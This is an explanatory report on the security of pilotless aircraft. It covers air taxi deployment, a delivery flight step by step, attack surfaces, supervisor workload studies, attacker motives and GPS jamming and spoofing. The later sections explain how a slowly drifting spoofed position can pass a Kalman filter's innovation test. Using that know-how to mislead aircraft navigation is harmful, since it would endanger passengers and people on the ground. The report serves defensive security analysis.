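# Security risks of AI-driven pilotless aircraft in passenger transport, delivery and military use

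## Pilotless aircraft in service and how they fly

An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. The term therefore covers both a quadcopter small enough for a backpack and an air taxi carrying two passengers. Software does most of the flying. A remote supervisor, a person on the ground who watches one or more automated flights, can intervene if something goes wrong.

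UAVs now carry passengers on trial services, deliver goods, and fly military missions from cargo runs to strikes. An attack that brings down a delivery drone endangers people on the ground, while one that brings down an air taxi also endangers its passengers, who usually have no way to take control. Military aircraft face an enemy who is trying to bring them down.

Most news coverage of "flying taxis" is about eVTOLs, electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. An eVTOL can be piloted or pilotless, and headlines often omit this detail.

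### Air taxis with a pilot and without one

EHang, a Chinese manufacturer, builds the best-known pilotless air taxi, the EH216-S, which has two seats and 16 rotors. *活力中国调研行|科幻成真！合肥骆岗公园“空中飞的”开展商业化试运行* (2026), a report by the Anhui news outlet 大皖新闻, gives it a range of about 30 kilometres and a top speed of 130 kilometres an hour. The aircraft flies a fixed sightseeing loop from Luogang Park in Hefei, Anhui's capital. It holds Chinese certificates for its design, production and airworthiness. Hey Airlines, a joint venture between EHang and the city, operates the flights and has had an operating certificate since March 2025.

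Reports disagree about whether the public can buy a seat. Daleo (2025) wrote in *China approves passenger operations with self flying electric aircraft* that customers in Guangzhou and Hefei "can now buy tickets". Moran (2026) reported in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* that sightseeing tickets for pilotless two-seaters were on sale in two Chinese cities by July 2026. Reporters who visited the Hefei site found otherwise. In *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, 吴 (2026) reported learning there in mid-July that Hefei was still in trial operation and had no approval to sell to the public. In early August, Jiang Chuanjin, the operator's director of government and legal affairs, told 大皖新闻 that the flights were mainly for invited customers and media.

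EHang's own statements confirm the local reports. The company expected ticketed flights to begin in March 2026, according to Urban Air Mobility News' *EHang announces Q4, year-end results* (2026). It was still preparing for them in its next quarterly statement, quoted in Urban Air Mobility News' *EHang last quarter results*. After a piloted light aircraft crashed in China in late June, EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, told investors that the crash had no direct connection with the company's aircraft, but that the regulator's general caution afterwards had delayed the Hefei approval. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes an "indefinite regulatory stall at home". The confusion probably began because the operating certificate allows Hey Airlines to fly people but, as 吴 explains, selling tickets to the public needs a further approval.

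*Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026) reports over 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, citing an EHang executive in September. A month earlier, 大皖新闻 had reported just over 3,000 for Hefei and Guangzhou together. The two counts may start from different dates, since EHang's figure of 3,000 begins with the operating certificates of March 2025 and the 5,000 has no stated start. Either way, the total is a few thousand short flights by the company's own count. Even 5,000 flights without an accident would only rule out accident rates above roughly one in 1,700 flights at 95% confidence, using the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of flights. The flights also do not show how the aircraft would respond to attacks that nobody has tried.

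Some reports give a much larger number, nearly 100,000 flights in 23 countries. Xinhua's *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026) attributes these flights to the EH216-S alone. 吴, reporting on EHang's quarterly results, attributes them to the whole EH216 series, which includes firefighting and cargo versions. The second reading seems safer. The list of countries keeps growing, and in November 2026 Sri Lanka approved tests of the EH216-S. Xinhua's *Sri Lanka licenses Chinese manufacturer to test pilotless air taxi service* (2026) names the aviation minister and his deputy as the first passengers, on a short flight in Colombo.

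American air taxis, by contrast, have pilots. In March 2026, a pilot flew the S4, an air taxi made by the Californian company Joby Aviation, around San Francisco Bay. By then Joby's fleet had logged more than 50,000 miles, according to the company's *Joby Completes Piloted Electric Air Taxi Flight Across San Francisco Bay* (2026). Archer Aviation designed its Midnight for a pilot and four passengers. Archer and Beta Technologies began carrying passengers in November under a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026) reports, and Joby has applied for the same certificate.

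These companies also fly in the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, a White House-backed programme to test new aircraft in ordinary airspace. On 30 October, Joby's S4 and Beta's CX300, an electric aeroplane, crossed Tampa Bay side by side in about 20 minutes. AIN's *Joby and Beta Kick Off Florida eIPP Flights* (2026) reports that Beta has made 14 flights in Florida, covering nearly 700 nautical miles. The programme also includes pilotless flying, though little so far. AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted EVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) reports that Elroy Air carried out the programme's first remotely piloted cargo demonstration in Louisiana on 31 August.

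Moran expected a premium airport shuttle to open in Dubai during 2026. Joby signed an agreement with the city's transport authority in 2024 to run its air taxis there, so the flights will most likely have a pilot on board, at least at first.

Joby also has an autonomous flight project separate from its air taxi. In September 2026 the company announced the first autonomous flight across the United States, which covered 3,199 miles in stages from California to North Carolina. The aircraft was a converted Cessna Caravan, a conventional single-engine aeroplane. According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), software handled the taxiing, take-offs, navigation and landings, and steered around thunderstorms, while people on the ground supervised from up to 2,323 miles away. A safety pilot was on board but never touched the controls.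 The flight was a real achievement for the software, but it is weaker evidence about flying with nobody on board, because the pilot could have stepped in if anything failed.

### Parcels, blood samples and military cargo

Pilotless aircraft already make routine deliveries. Zipline, an American company that began by flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in 2016, announced its millionth commercial delivery in April 2024. Most services are far smaller. Apian, which runs drone deliveries for Britain's National Health Service, has carried more than 13,000 clinical items across London since October 2024, according to DroneXL's *Apian Drones Flew 13,000 NHS Items. One Render Shows the Blood Route* (2026). One canister holds several samples, so there were fewer flights than items.

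The same automated Caravan flew in a US Air Force exercise in the Pacific in 2025. It logged more than 7,000 miles in about 40 flight hours, with a safety pilot again on board and operators mostly in Guam, over 3,000 miles away, according to Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology*. The military is interested in the aircraft partly because it is flexible. It can take a new flight plan mid-mission and land at airfields it has never used, using onboard sensors and outside imagery, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*.

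Most civil services require much less than that. When an Apian designer plotted the flight logs of the blood-sample route on a model of London, hundreds of flights formed a single band along the river. Hefei's air taxi repeats one loop. "Autonomous" in such cases means that nobody moves the controls during the flight, which does not imply that a trained AI model decides where to go. An aircraft can follow a whole stored path using written rules and classical control theory, with hardly any learned components (software whose behaviour comes from training on data).

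### One delivery, from order to return

The London blood route is a good example because so much information about it is public. It connects Guy's Hospital with St Thomas' Hospital, 2.1 kilometres away. A courier takes more than half an hour by road. The current aircraft, the Matternet M2, takes around four minutes, cruising at a height of about 90 metres and a speed of 60 kilometres an hour. It cruises for roughly two of those minutes and spends most of the rest climbing and descending. Delivery drones differ in detail, and the M2's software may depart from the general pattern at any step.

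**Order.** A laboratory worker packs the samples and requests a flight, giving the destination and weight. The operator's fleet software, which typically runs on a cloud server, can use simple rules to assign an aircraft with enough charge. A large operator might add a machine-learning component to forecast demand. A mistake in the forecast would delay a parcel but would not send an aircraft anywhere dangerous.

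The UK Civil Aviation Authority has approved flights on this route until February 2027, so the software loads a stored path and checks it against the day's weather, temporary airspace closures and other flights. In busier airspace, some of this data comes from a traffic service provider, a company whose software plans drone flights and keeps them apart. Written rules work well for these checks, which compare places, heights and times.

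**Take-off.** The aircraft tests its battery, motors and sensors before it climbs. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measure rotation and acceleration, and a barometer gives height from air pressure. If a reading falls outside its limits, the aircraft follows a written rule and cancels the flight.

**Position estimate.** In flight, the aircraft has to work out where it is many times a second. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi et al., 2026) describes the usual method for eVTOLs, which combines satellite navigation, such as the American GPS, with readings from the accelerometers and gyroscopes. Small drones use much the same method.

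Each satellite broadcasts its location and the time. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get a range:

measured range = distance to the satellite + c × b

Here c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's cheap clock. The receiver must solve for four unknowns, b and the three coordinates of the aircraft's position, so it needs at least four satellites.

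Accelerometers fill the gaps between satellite fixes, but their errors build up fast, so a low-cost drone cannot estimate its position accurately for long without an outside reference. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t². That is 18 metres after one minute and 288 metres after the full four minutes, more than a tenth of the whole route.

A Kalman filter, a standard piece of statistics with no training in it, merges the two sources. It predicts the new position from the motion sensors and then corrects the prediction with the satellite fix:

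new estimate = prediction + K × (fix − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance, or expected squared error, of the prediction, and R is the variance of the fix. If P is 4 square metres and R is 1, then K is 0.8, and the estimate moves four fifths of the way to the fix. Real filters also track speed and tilt and use matrices, but the logic is the same. A "loosely coupled" filter uses the position calculated by the receiver, while a "tightly coupled" one uses the separate satellite ranges. Tight coupling requires more computation but, as Ghazanfari and colleagues note, works better among tall buildings.

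R describes ordinary noise. The basic formula has no term for a falsified fix, so a convincing false signal gets the same weight as a real one.

**Obstacle detection.** On a surveyed route, the stored map and the cruising height keep a drone clear of buildings, which leaves birds, helicopters and other drones to avoid. Many aircraft broadcast their identity and position by radio, using a system called ADS-B. To detect things that don't broadcast, a drone may have cameras, radar, or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software can handle a lidar reading with a written rule, such as a minimum distance, but recognising a helicopter in a camera image usually takes a neural network trained on labelled pictures. Image recognition is where a delivery drone is most likely to use a learned component, though some drones on fixed routes don't use one.

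**Planning.** The aircraft flies toward the next point on its stored path. If the battery runs low, the wind rises or something blocks the way, it chooses from a few set responses, such as waiting in the air, turning back or landing at a prepared site. Engineers normally write the conditions that trigger each response by hand. Researchers also train neural networks to plan whole paths, but these are of little use on a four-minute shuttle flight between two hospitals.

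**Motor control.** A chain of control loops turns the plan into rotor speeds. The outermost loop compares the planned position with the estimated one and sets a target velocity. The next loop converts that velocity into a tilt of the aircraft, and the inner loops convert the tilt into a rate of rotation and then into commands for each motor, often hundreds of times a second. The loops do this by arithmetic, using constants that engineers have tuned in advance. They cannot check the position estimate they receive, so if the estimate is 50 metres off, the aircraft will fly 50 metres from where it should be even when the loops work correctly.

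**Drop and return.** Satellite navigation may be too coarse for the last few metres, so a downward camera can look for a printed marker on the landing pad, which software can locate with plain geometry. Lowering parcels into gardens is harder because the drone must check that the ground is clear of people and washing lines, a task better suited to a learned component. After the delivery, the aircraft repeats the checks, flies home and saves its log to the operator's database.

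Throughout the flight, a radio or cellular connection called the command link carries orders to the aircraft and status reports back. How good the link must be depends on what the person at the other end has to do. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite data rates of up to 100 megabits a second for remote piloting and delays as short as 10 milliseconds for safety-critical manoeuvres. A supervisor who only needs to order a return or a landing can use a much less capable link, and a drone following a stored path can often finish its flight if the link fails.

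### Where an attacker could get in

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm of any cause, while security is protection against deliberate interference. A security failure can become a safety failure, but a design that handles accidents well may do little against an attacker. For example, an EHang executive told 闫 that the EH216-S has 16 rotors and can keep flying after some of them fail. The extra rotors would not protect it against a false position, which would make all 16 send it the wrong way.

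A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider or insider can feed it data, change it or block it. Ghazanfari and colleagues list threats to twelve subsystems of an eVTOL. Some of these subsystems, such as the pilot's tablet and voice radio with air traffic control, are largely irrelevant to a parcel drone with no crew. The threats to the others apply fairly directly to the London flight.

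| Point of entry | Steps that depend on it | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet software and its accounts | Order, route approval, return | Use stolen credentials to send, cancel or redirect flights |
| Feeds from traffic and weather services | Route approval, planning | Insert false closures, or hide real ones behind old data |
| Stored maps and routes | Route approval, obstacle detection, planning | Delete an obstacle or move a landing site |
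| Satellite navigation signals | Position estimate and every later step | Drown them in noise (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing) |
| Command link | Supervision throughout the flight | Block it, or forge orders and status reports |
| ADS-B broadcasts | Obstacle detection | Invent aircraft that do not exist, since the messages have no encryption or proof of origin |
| Cameras, lidar and radar | Obstacle detection, landing | Show a pattern that misleads a detector, or send false echoes |
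| Software updates and suppliers' parts | Potentially every step | Plant malicious code before the aircraft leaves the ground |

Few of these entry points involve AI. On a fixed route like London's, a trained detector may be only one component among many, or absent, and an attacker who can falsify the position estimate does not need to fool the detector. As aircraft take on harder jobs, such as choosing a clear patch of ground in an unfamiliar garden, learned components add new entry points, and the older ones remain.

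The entry points also differ in how many aircraft they reach. Someone with a radio transmitter generally affects the aircraft within its range, and has to be near the route or have equipment there. Fleet software and suppliers' updates reach every aircraft that relies on them, from anywhere with a network connection. A fault in either can affect the order, the map and the flight plan at once.

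## Who might attack, and what changes with no pilot on board

The usual argument that pilotless services are harder to secure than piloted ones has four premises:

- A pilot can compare the instruments with the view from the window, and nobody does this on a pilotless aircraft.
- One remote supervisor may watch many aircraft, so each one gets little human attention.
- Flying without a pilot takes more data connections, and each connection is a possible way in.
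- The same software flies every aircraft in the fleet, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it everywhere.

All four are partly true. But the fair comparison is with real pilots and real airliners, which have weaknesses of their own.

### The pilot as an independent check

A pilot on board who sees a motorway where the map shows a landing pad can stop trusting the map. A remote supervisor mostly sees what the aircraft's sensors and the command link deliver, so false data can mislead both the aircraft and the supervisor. The Air Line Pilots Association, a union with an interest in the matter, has argued that a remote pilot lacks the full awareness of one on board, according to AEROSPACE's *Remote pilots and ‘shared fates’*.

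Experiments suggest that pilots are slow to make this check and often misread what they find. Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, put 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172 and falsified its navigation and speed readings on three flights. The false course led to the wrong airport on one flight and, in bad weather, to the wrong one of two parallel runways on another. On the third, the displayed airspeed fell to zero soon after take-off. The students took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond; beginners averaged 52 seconds and the most experienced group 42. At top speed, the EH216-S flies about 1.7 kilometres in 46.7 seconds.

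All the students first assumed that an instrument or radio had failed. That guess is dangerous because a pilot who blames one broken instrument may keep trusting others that use the same false signal. Some students flew in ways that would have been hazardous in a real aircraft.

The students had no alarms or air traffic controller to warn them, which made the test harder than real life. But the researchers couldn't falsify the moving map, which made the test easier because the map kept showing the true position.

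Professional pilots had trouble too. In *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), 30 qualified Airbus A320 pilots flew a simulator under radio attacks on its collision avoidance, ground-proximity warning and instrument landing systems. In one scenario, a "pull up" alarm sounded about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach, as it might if an attacker sent false radar pulses from below. The attacks led pilots to break off landings, swerve to avoid aircraft that did not exist and divert to other airports. In 38% of cases, they eventually switched off the attacked safety system. That may be sensible after repeated false alarms, but it leaves the aircraft unprotected against a real hazard. The study deliberately avoided scenarios that put the aircraft at risk of crashing, so its results don't show how often a pilot would prevent a crash that software would not.

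Automation can react much faster than 46 seconds, but its speed only helps if something on board can detect that the data is wrong. A pilot should therefore be compared with an aircraft that cross-checks its sensors. Removing the pilot from an aircraft without such checks removes a slow, unreliable safeguard without replacing it.

The pilot can also be the attacker. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A pilotless aircraft removes that danger but moves some of the trust to the control room and the software team, where one malicious employee may be able to interfere with many aircraft. An operator can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve dangerous commands, as long as the software enforces the rule.

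### One supervisor, many aircraft

American rules for small drones allow a person to fly only one at a time without a waiver, as *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI systems for engineering and operations, explains. Companies want higher ratios because labour is expensive. Researchers often estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a drone does useful work after an operator attends to it, and interaction time is how long that attention takes. A drone that works for ten minutes per minute of attention has a fan-out of ten, meaning one person could in theory manage ten of them.

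*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six experienced drone pilots could supervise several drones at once, using headsets that showed a three-dimensional model of a city district. Each pilot had seven minutes to inspect buildings with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, some of which lost their satellite signal along the way. The researchers froze the simulation three times per session and asked which drones had stopped, why, and how many would stop next. The pilots' average score on these questions was 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Self-rated workload rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. With fifteen drones, several pilots stopped trying to improve routes and mostly responded to alarms. One said that five would be comfortable, ten "will be pushing it", and fifteen was only for a simulator.

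*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger test with very different results. Six pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, each supervised about 30 simulated delivery drones for an hour and then, in a second session, an average of 76. Their workload, estimated from body sensors and eye tracking, stayed in the normal range, and they answered 93% to 96% of the awareness questions correctly. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft make pilots perform worse.

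The pilots had different jobs, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Xu's pilots steered individual drones around problems. Wing's drones handle most problems themselves, and their pilots mainly watch for other aircraft and bad weather and decide whether to pause departures.

The pilots scored high on awareness, but several were slow to respond correctly when the weather changed. Most of the awareness questions asked whether the pilot expected to change anything soon, and the right answer was nearly always "no". Near the end of each hour, the on-screen weather report became bad enough that the pilot should have paused flights. In the first session, by the study's scoring, four of the six pilots had not responded correctly about two minutes later, and three still had not after more than five. They had been told roughly when to expect an update, although it appeared as plain text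 and not in their usual weather tools. They did better in the 76-drone session, but every pilot did that session second, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fleet size from practice.

The slow response to the weather fits older research on attention. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes the view that automation turns operators into monitors and so makes lapses more likely, however good the display is. It cites an earlier drone simulation in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings over a 32-minute session.

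The numbers under discussion for air taxis are much smaller. In January 2026, Aerospace America reported on work at NASA's Langley Research Center, where operators ran simulations with several aircraft and looked at mock-ups of a ten-aircraft display. The researchers believed that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task". Operators could deal with only one problem at a time.

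Six months later Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing a four-passenger air taxi with no cockpit, announced that a simulation with NASA supported having one person supervise three aircraft. The test ran for four days on routes between two Californian airfields 65 kilometres apart, with NASA supplying the air traffic controllers, and sometimes included more than one emergency at once, according to the journalist Paul Brinkmann. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports that the team measured response times, task delays, awareness and workload. Wisk declined to tell Brinkmann how many flights it had simulated, so outsiders can't work out how rare a mistake the test could have caught.

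One person supervised 100 air and ground robots in field trials for DARPA, the American defence research agency. *GURU* reports that this person's workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

These studies will not produce a single ratio. Military Aerospace's *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios* quotes a scientist on the project who says there is no systematic method for setting the ratio. According to Commercial UAV News, a NASA working group has found that traffic density, the size of the area and the supervisor's role also matter.

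The bigger gap for security is that these tests covered weather, traffic and technical faults, but not deliberate attacks. Fan-out is an average that works best when problems arrive one at a time, and an attacker can cause many at once. Suppose jamming near a depot puts 30 drones into a fault state together, and each needs 30 seconds of a supervisor's attention. The last drone waits 14 and a half minutes, longer than many delivery flights last. A supervisor who copes well with 76 healthy drones could fail completely in such an attack.

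The solution is to let the supervisor act on the whole fleet at once, or to have each drone land by itself. Wing's pilots can already pause all departures with one action. However, an attacker who gains access to such a command can ground the fleet.

### More connections and shared software

The argument about connections comes mostly from air taxi planning. In an essay for Aerospace America, Monsalve, Yang and Jordan of the American nonprofit CNA argue that air taxis will have a larger attack surface than traditional aviation, because private suppliers will provide services that the FAA now runs on its own secured network and the aircraft will need regular updates to software from many vendors.

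This is true, but piloted air taxis will use many of the same suppliers and updates, and the first aircraft in the essay's scenario have pilots. Removing the pilot adds fewer connections than the argument implies, mainly the command link and the feeds that replace a pilot's eyes. What happens when a connection fails also matters more than how many there are. For example, a drone on a stored path can often finish its flight without the command link.

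Money may be a larger problem. In *Cracking the cybersecurity code for AAM* (Hein, 2024), Aharon David, a cybersecurity expert at the consulting firm AFuzion, says that airliners have a heavily protected envelope around critical systems such as flight control. Air taxi makers are much smaller, and David sees a temptation to protect critical and non-critical systems with one scheme. A weakness in the passenger Wi-Fi could then give an attacker a way into the flight controls. This would be bad design with or without a pilot, but a pilot might notice the effects of an attack.

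Attackers can also use a drone's connections to reach other systems. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss, in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, point out that an attacker may care about a drone only because it is the least protected device on an organisation's network. In a hospital, an attacker could enter through the delivery system to reach patient records.

Piloted airliners of one type also share much of their software. Durieux and colleagues want better training for pilots against false satellite signals. That training would have to reach each pilot separately, whereas an operator could send an improved check to a whole pilotless fleet in one update. But an attack on shared software can affect every aircraft at once, while the fix comes only after someone has noticed the attack and found its cause. The operator may have to ground the whole fleet in the meantime.

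The four premises therefore support a narrower claim than the original one. A pilotless service has no one on board who can take over without a data link, and a single successful attack or tired supervisor can affect more aircraft, but the service is not always easier to break into.

### What different attackers want

Smith and colleagues consider activists, terrorists and states as possible attackers. Sheh and colleagues add extortionists who use ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until the organisation pays. Thieves and insiders could also attack.

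| Attacker | Main aim | Likely means | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | The cargo or the aircraft | Seizing a drone at its landing point, or forcing it down | Lost goods or medicines, people hit by a falling drone |
| Extortionists | Payment | Ransomware in fleet software, stolen video and customer data | A grounded fleet, leaked data |
| Activists | Publicity | Radio interference, blocked landing sites | Delays and diversions |
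| Insiders | Money, revenge, or aims of someone who pressures them | Valid passwords, access to aircraft during maintenance | Almost anything, including smuggling and sabotage |
| Terrorists | Deaths and fear | Explosives in luggage or cargo, a diverted aircraft | Injured passengers and bystanders |
| States | Intelligence, or disruption in a crisis | Powerful transmitters, long-term access to suppliers | Captured aircraft, quiet data collection, many fleets grounded at once |

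Attackers' aims affect which defences matter. An extortionist wants to hold a working fleet to ransom, so has little reason to crash it. A state usually wants to avoid being identified, but a terrorist may not care. Few of these attackers need much money. Smith and colleagues assumed a budget of $10,000 to $15,000 for radio equipment that could reach aircraft in flight.

An air taxi used as a weapon could kill people in a crowd, but it could not damage a large building as badly as an airliner can. The EH216-S air taxi weighs up to about 620 kilograms. At 130 kilometres an hour its kinetic energy is ½ × 620 × 36², or about 0.4 megajoules, roughly that of a family car at 85 kilometres an hour. A 70-tonne airliner at 250 metres a second has over 5,000 times as much, plus the energy in its fuel. This comparison leaves out explosives, which a small aircraft could carry to a target.

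Data theft could continue for years without anyone noticing. A drone that lowers parcels into gardens may film those gardens, and its delivery records can show who receives medicine and when somebody is home. These records, if stolen, would be useful to burglars and foreign intelligence services.

### What has happened so far

*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) opens with three of the best-known cases, all military. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. The same year, a virus that recorded pilots' keystrokes spread through systems for Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base. In 2012 an S-100 drone crashed into its control vehicle in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two.

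Only the virus is clearly a software compromise. Shrestha and colleagues present the RQ-170 as a victim of jamming and false satellite signals, but *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, traces that account to an interview with an Iranian engineer. For the S-100, the survey says only that South Korea's military was reportedly investigating whether North Korean interference was to blame.

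Attacks on civil deliveries have included simple violence. In June 2024, police arrested a man in Florida for shooting at a Walmart delivery drone. In a more sophisticated demonstration, Shepard and colleagues used a transmitter half a mile away to make a university drone's receiver falsely indicate that the aircraft was rising, and the drone descended in response. The test showed that the method works on a real aircraft under conditions the researchers controlled.

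The hijacking of an air taxi with passengers is still hypothetical. Monsalve and colleagues illustrate their warning with a story set in 2045, in which an attack on a landing site's computers leaves an air taxi hovering. The lack of real cases is weak evidence of safety, because there have so far been very few pilotless air taxis to attack.

### Passengers, parcels and landing sites

Some attacks don't require hacking. American heliports and small general-aviation airports have not had to meet the security requirements of commercial airports, Gaël Le Bris of the engineering firm WSP told Hein. Passengers might face airline-style screening if their air taxi shares a terminal with scheduled airlines, but might not if it lands at a separate site outside. Le Bris thinks full screening may not always be warranted at small airports, though companies could choose it for consistency. Companies will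 have a commercial reason to resist screening, since a ten-minute queue would cancel much of the time saved by a ten-minute flight.

On a small air taxi, the pilot is also the only member of staff. If a passenger panics or attacks another, a remote supervisor can speak to the cabin and order a landing but cannot restrain anyone. A full 30-kilometre flight in an EH216-S takes about 14 minutes at top speed, so help could be several minutes away. Selling the whole cabin to one group would at least avoid putting strangers together. A cabin camera would help the supervisor but create more video that someone could steal. Removing the flight controls from the cabin has a clear advantage, because a violent passenger cannot seize them.

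The security risk from parcels depends largely on who packs them. On the London blood route, the hospitals know who packs the samples. A service that collected parcels from the public would find screening much harder, because weighing a box doesn't reveal what is in it. Shrestha and colleagues cite the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which includes smuggling among its categories of drone misuse.

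Someone who wants to drop a bomb could simply buy a drone. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) notes that manufacturers often load no-fly zones in advance, but authorities have few ways to enforce temporary ones against a drone that ignores them. But a delivery service offers an attacker an aircraft that people expect to see over a crowd or on a hospital roof.

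Landing sites may be the hardest places to protect because there will be so many. David expects air taxis to involve at least ten times as many personnel as airline operations, and asks how anyone will vet them all. Someone with physical access to a parked aircraft may not need to defeat its radio security. The virus at Creech spread on removable drives, even though classified and public networks were kept separate. The crudest attack is to stand on the landing pad so that aircraft can't land. An aircraft low on charge then needs a second pad within reach, and somebody has to make sure one is free.

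## Jamming and faking satellite navigation

Satellite navigation is the most obvious target for an attacker who wants to mislead a drone from a distance. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones rely only on GPS to follow a route, stay out of forbidden areas and return home. Jamming drowns the satellite signals in noise, so the receiver can't compute a position. Spoofing supplies false signals, so the receiver computes a wrong position and marks it as valid. A jammed drone can start its emergency routine at once, but a spoofed one may keep flying normally in the wrong direction.

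### A faint signal that anyone can copy

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, and a signal from directly overhead takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive. The receiver uses the travel time to measure its range to each satellite, which places it somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. It starts from a guess at its position and clock error, calculates the ranges it would measure there, and adjusts the guess until the calculated and measured ranges agree. Because the signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, tiny changes in arrival time can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

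If every signal arrives equally late, the receiver treats the delay as an error in its own clock, so only its computed time changes. Delays that differ between satellites shift the computed position. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists time shifts among the symptoms of spoofing, along with false terrain alarms and odd differences between ground speed and airspeed.

Satellite navigation signals are weak mainly because of distance. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a signal sent from one kilometre away arrives about 400 million times stronger than one sent at the same power from a navigation satellite. The signals are also easy to imitate. Civil signals use published codes and a predictable message format, as *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) explains. Most carry no proof of where they came from. Armed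 forces have their own encrypted signals.

### How a slow drift gets past the filter

The Kalman filter described earlier does offer some protection. Before it uses a satellite fix, it can compare the fix with its own prediction from the motion sensors. Engineers call the difference the innovation, and a common test is:

accept the fix if (fix − prediction)² / (P + R) ≤ threshold

P and R are again the variances of the prediction and the fix. With P = 4 square metres, R = 1 square metre and a threshold of 9 (three standard deviations), the filter accepts any fix within 6.7 metres of the prediction. It rejects one that suddenly appears 50 metres away.

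*Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) analyses the same test under attack. The innovation is then the sum of the filter's ordinary prediction error, ordinary measurement noise and the false offset. The test checks only this sum, so a small offset can pass as error that the designers chose to tolerate.

The accelerometer in the London example has a constant bias of 0.01 metres per second squared, which causes a position error of 18 metres after a minute, while the satellite fix stays correct. If the accelerometer were perfect and the satellite position drifted from the true position at the same rate, the two positions would separate along the same curve, and nothing in the filter's data would show which was wrong.

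The gap grows too slowly to look suspicious. At the end of the minute it is widening by 0.6 metres a second. If a fix arrives every second and the filter moves four fifths of the way towards each one, the innovation settles at roughly 0.75 metres, a ninth of the limit. Many filters also estimate the accelerometer's bias and subtract it. The false signal would make such a filter subtract a bias of 0.01 metres per second squared that a healthy sensor doesn't have, which would corrupt the backup too. Something similar has happened on airliners. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* describes spoofing that also corrupted the inertial reference system, the crew's usual fallback, because that system takes periodic updates from GPS.

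Better motion sensors make faked signals easier to detect. If engineers know that the accelerometer's bias cannot exceed 0.001 metres per second squared, sensor error accounts for at most 1.8 metres of drift in a minute, so an 18-metre discrepancy with the satellite position stands out. Such sensors are heavier and more expensive, which matters less on an air taxi than on a parcel drone.

### From the Texas tests to the Norwegian trials

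In 2012, Shepard and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin used a false signal to make a small helicopter drone descend at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The test became the first well-known proof that such a signal could steer a civil drone. The autopilot was working correctly, but the false signal made the helicopter appear to be climbing, so the autopilot lowered it to compensate. A safety pilot took manual control before the helicopter hit the ground.

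The test gave little evidence of how often an attack would work outside a test range. Height may be easier to protect than horizontal position, because a barometer measures it without satellites, as long as the software gives the barometer's readings enough weight.

Researchers can rarely repeat such tests outdoors because most countries ban transmitting interference on navigation frequencies. Much of the recent field evidence therefore comes from Jammertest, an annual event in the Norwegian village of Bleik, where the authorities allow such transmissions. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports on the 2024 event, where the team drove a car with receivers on its roof through the affected area. Jamming substantially reduced the accuracy of the receiver they examined, and spoofing produced false locations and times. The team wrote that the results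 were "as expected" and published the recordings because realistic data is scarce.

*Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports that when another team drove away from the transmitters at the same event, its receivers found their true positions again once hills or buildings blocked the interference. They failed again when the car came back into view of the transmitters. Aircraft equipment does not always recover promptly. EASA's guidance asks airlines to report cases where GPS stays unavailable for an unreasonable time after the aircraft has left the affected area.

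In its own walking and laboratory experiments, the same team found it hard to mislead a smartphone smoothly. The attack usually worked only after jamming had made the phone lose the real signals. A sudden loss of signal is therefore a warning to defenders, and software should treat the first position after an outage with suspicion. But the standard filter accepts a wider range of positions when fixes resume, because P grows during the outage.

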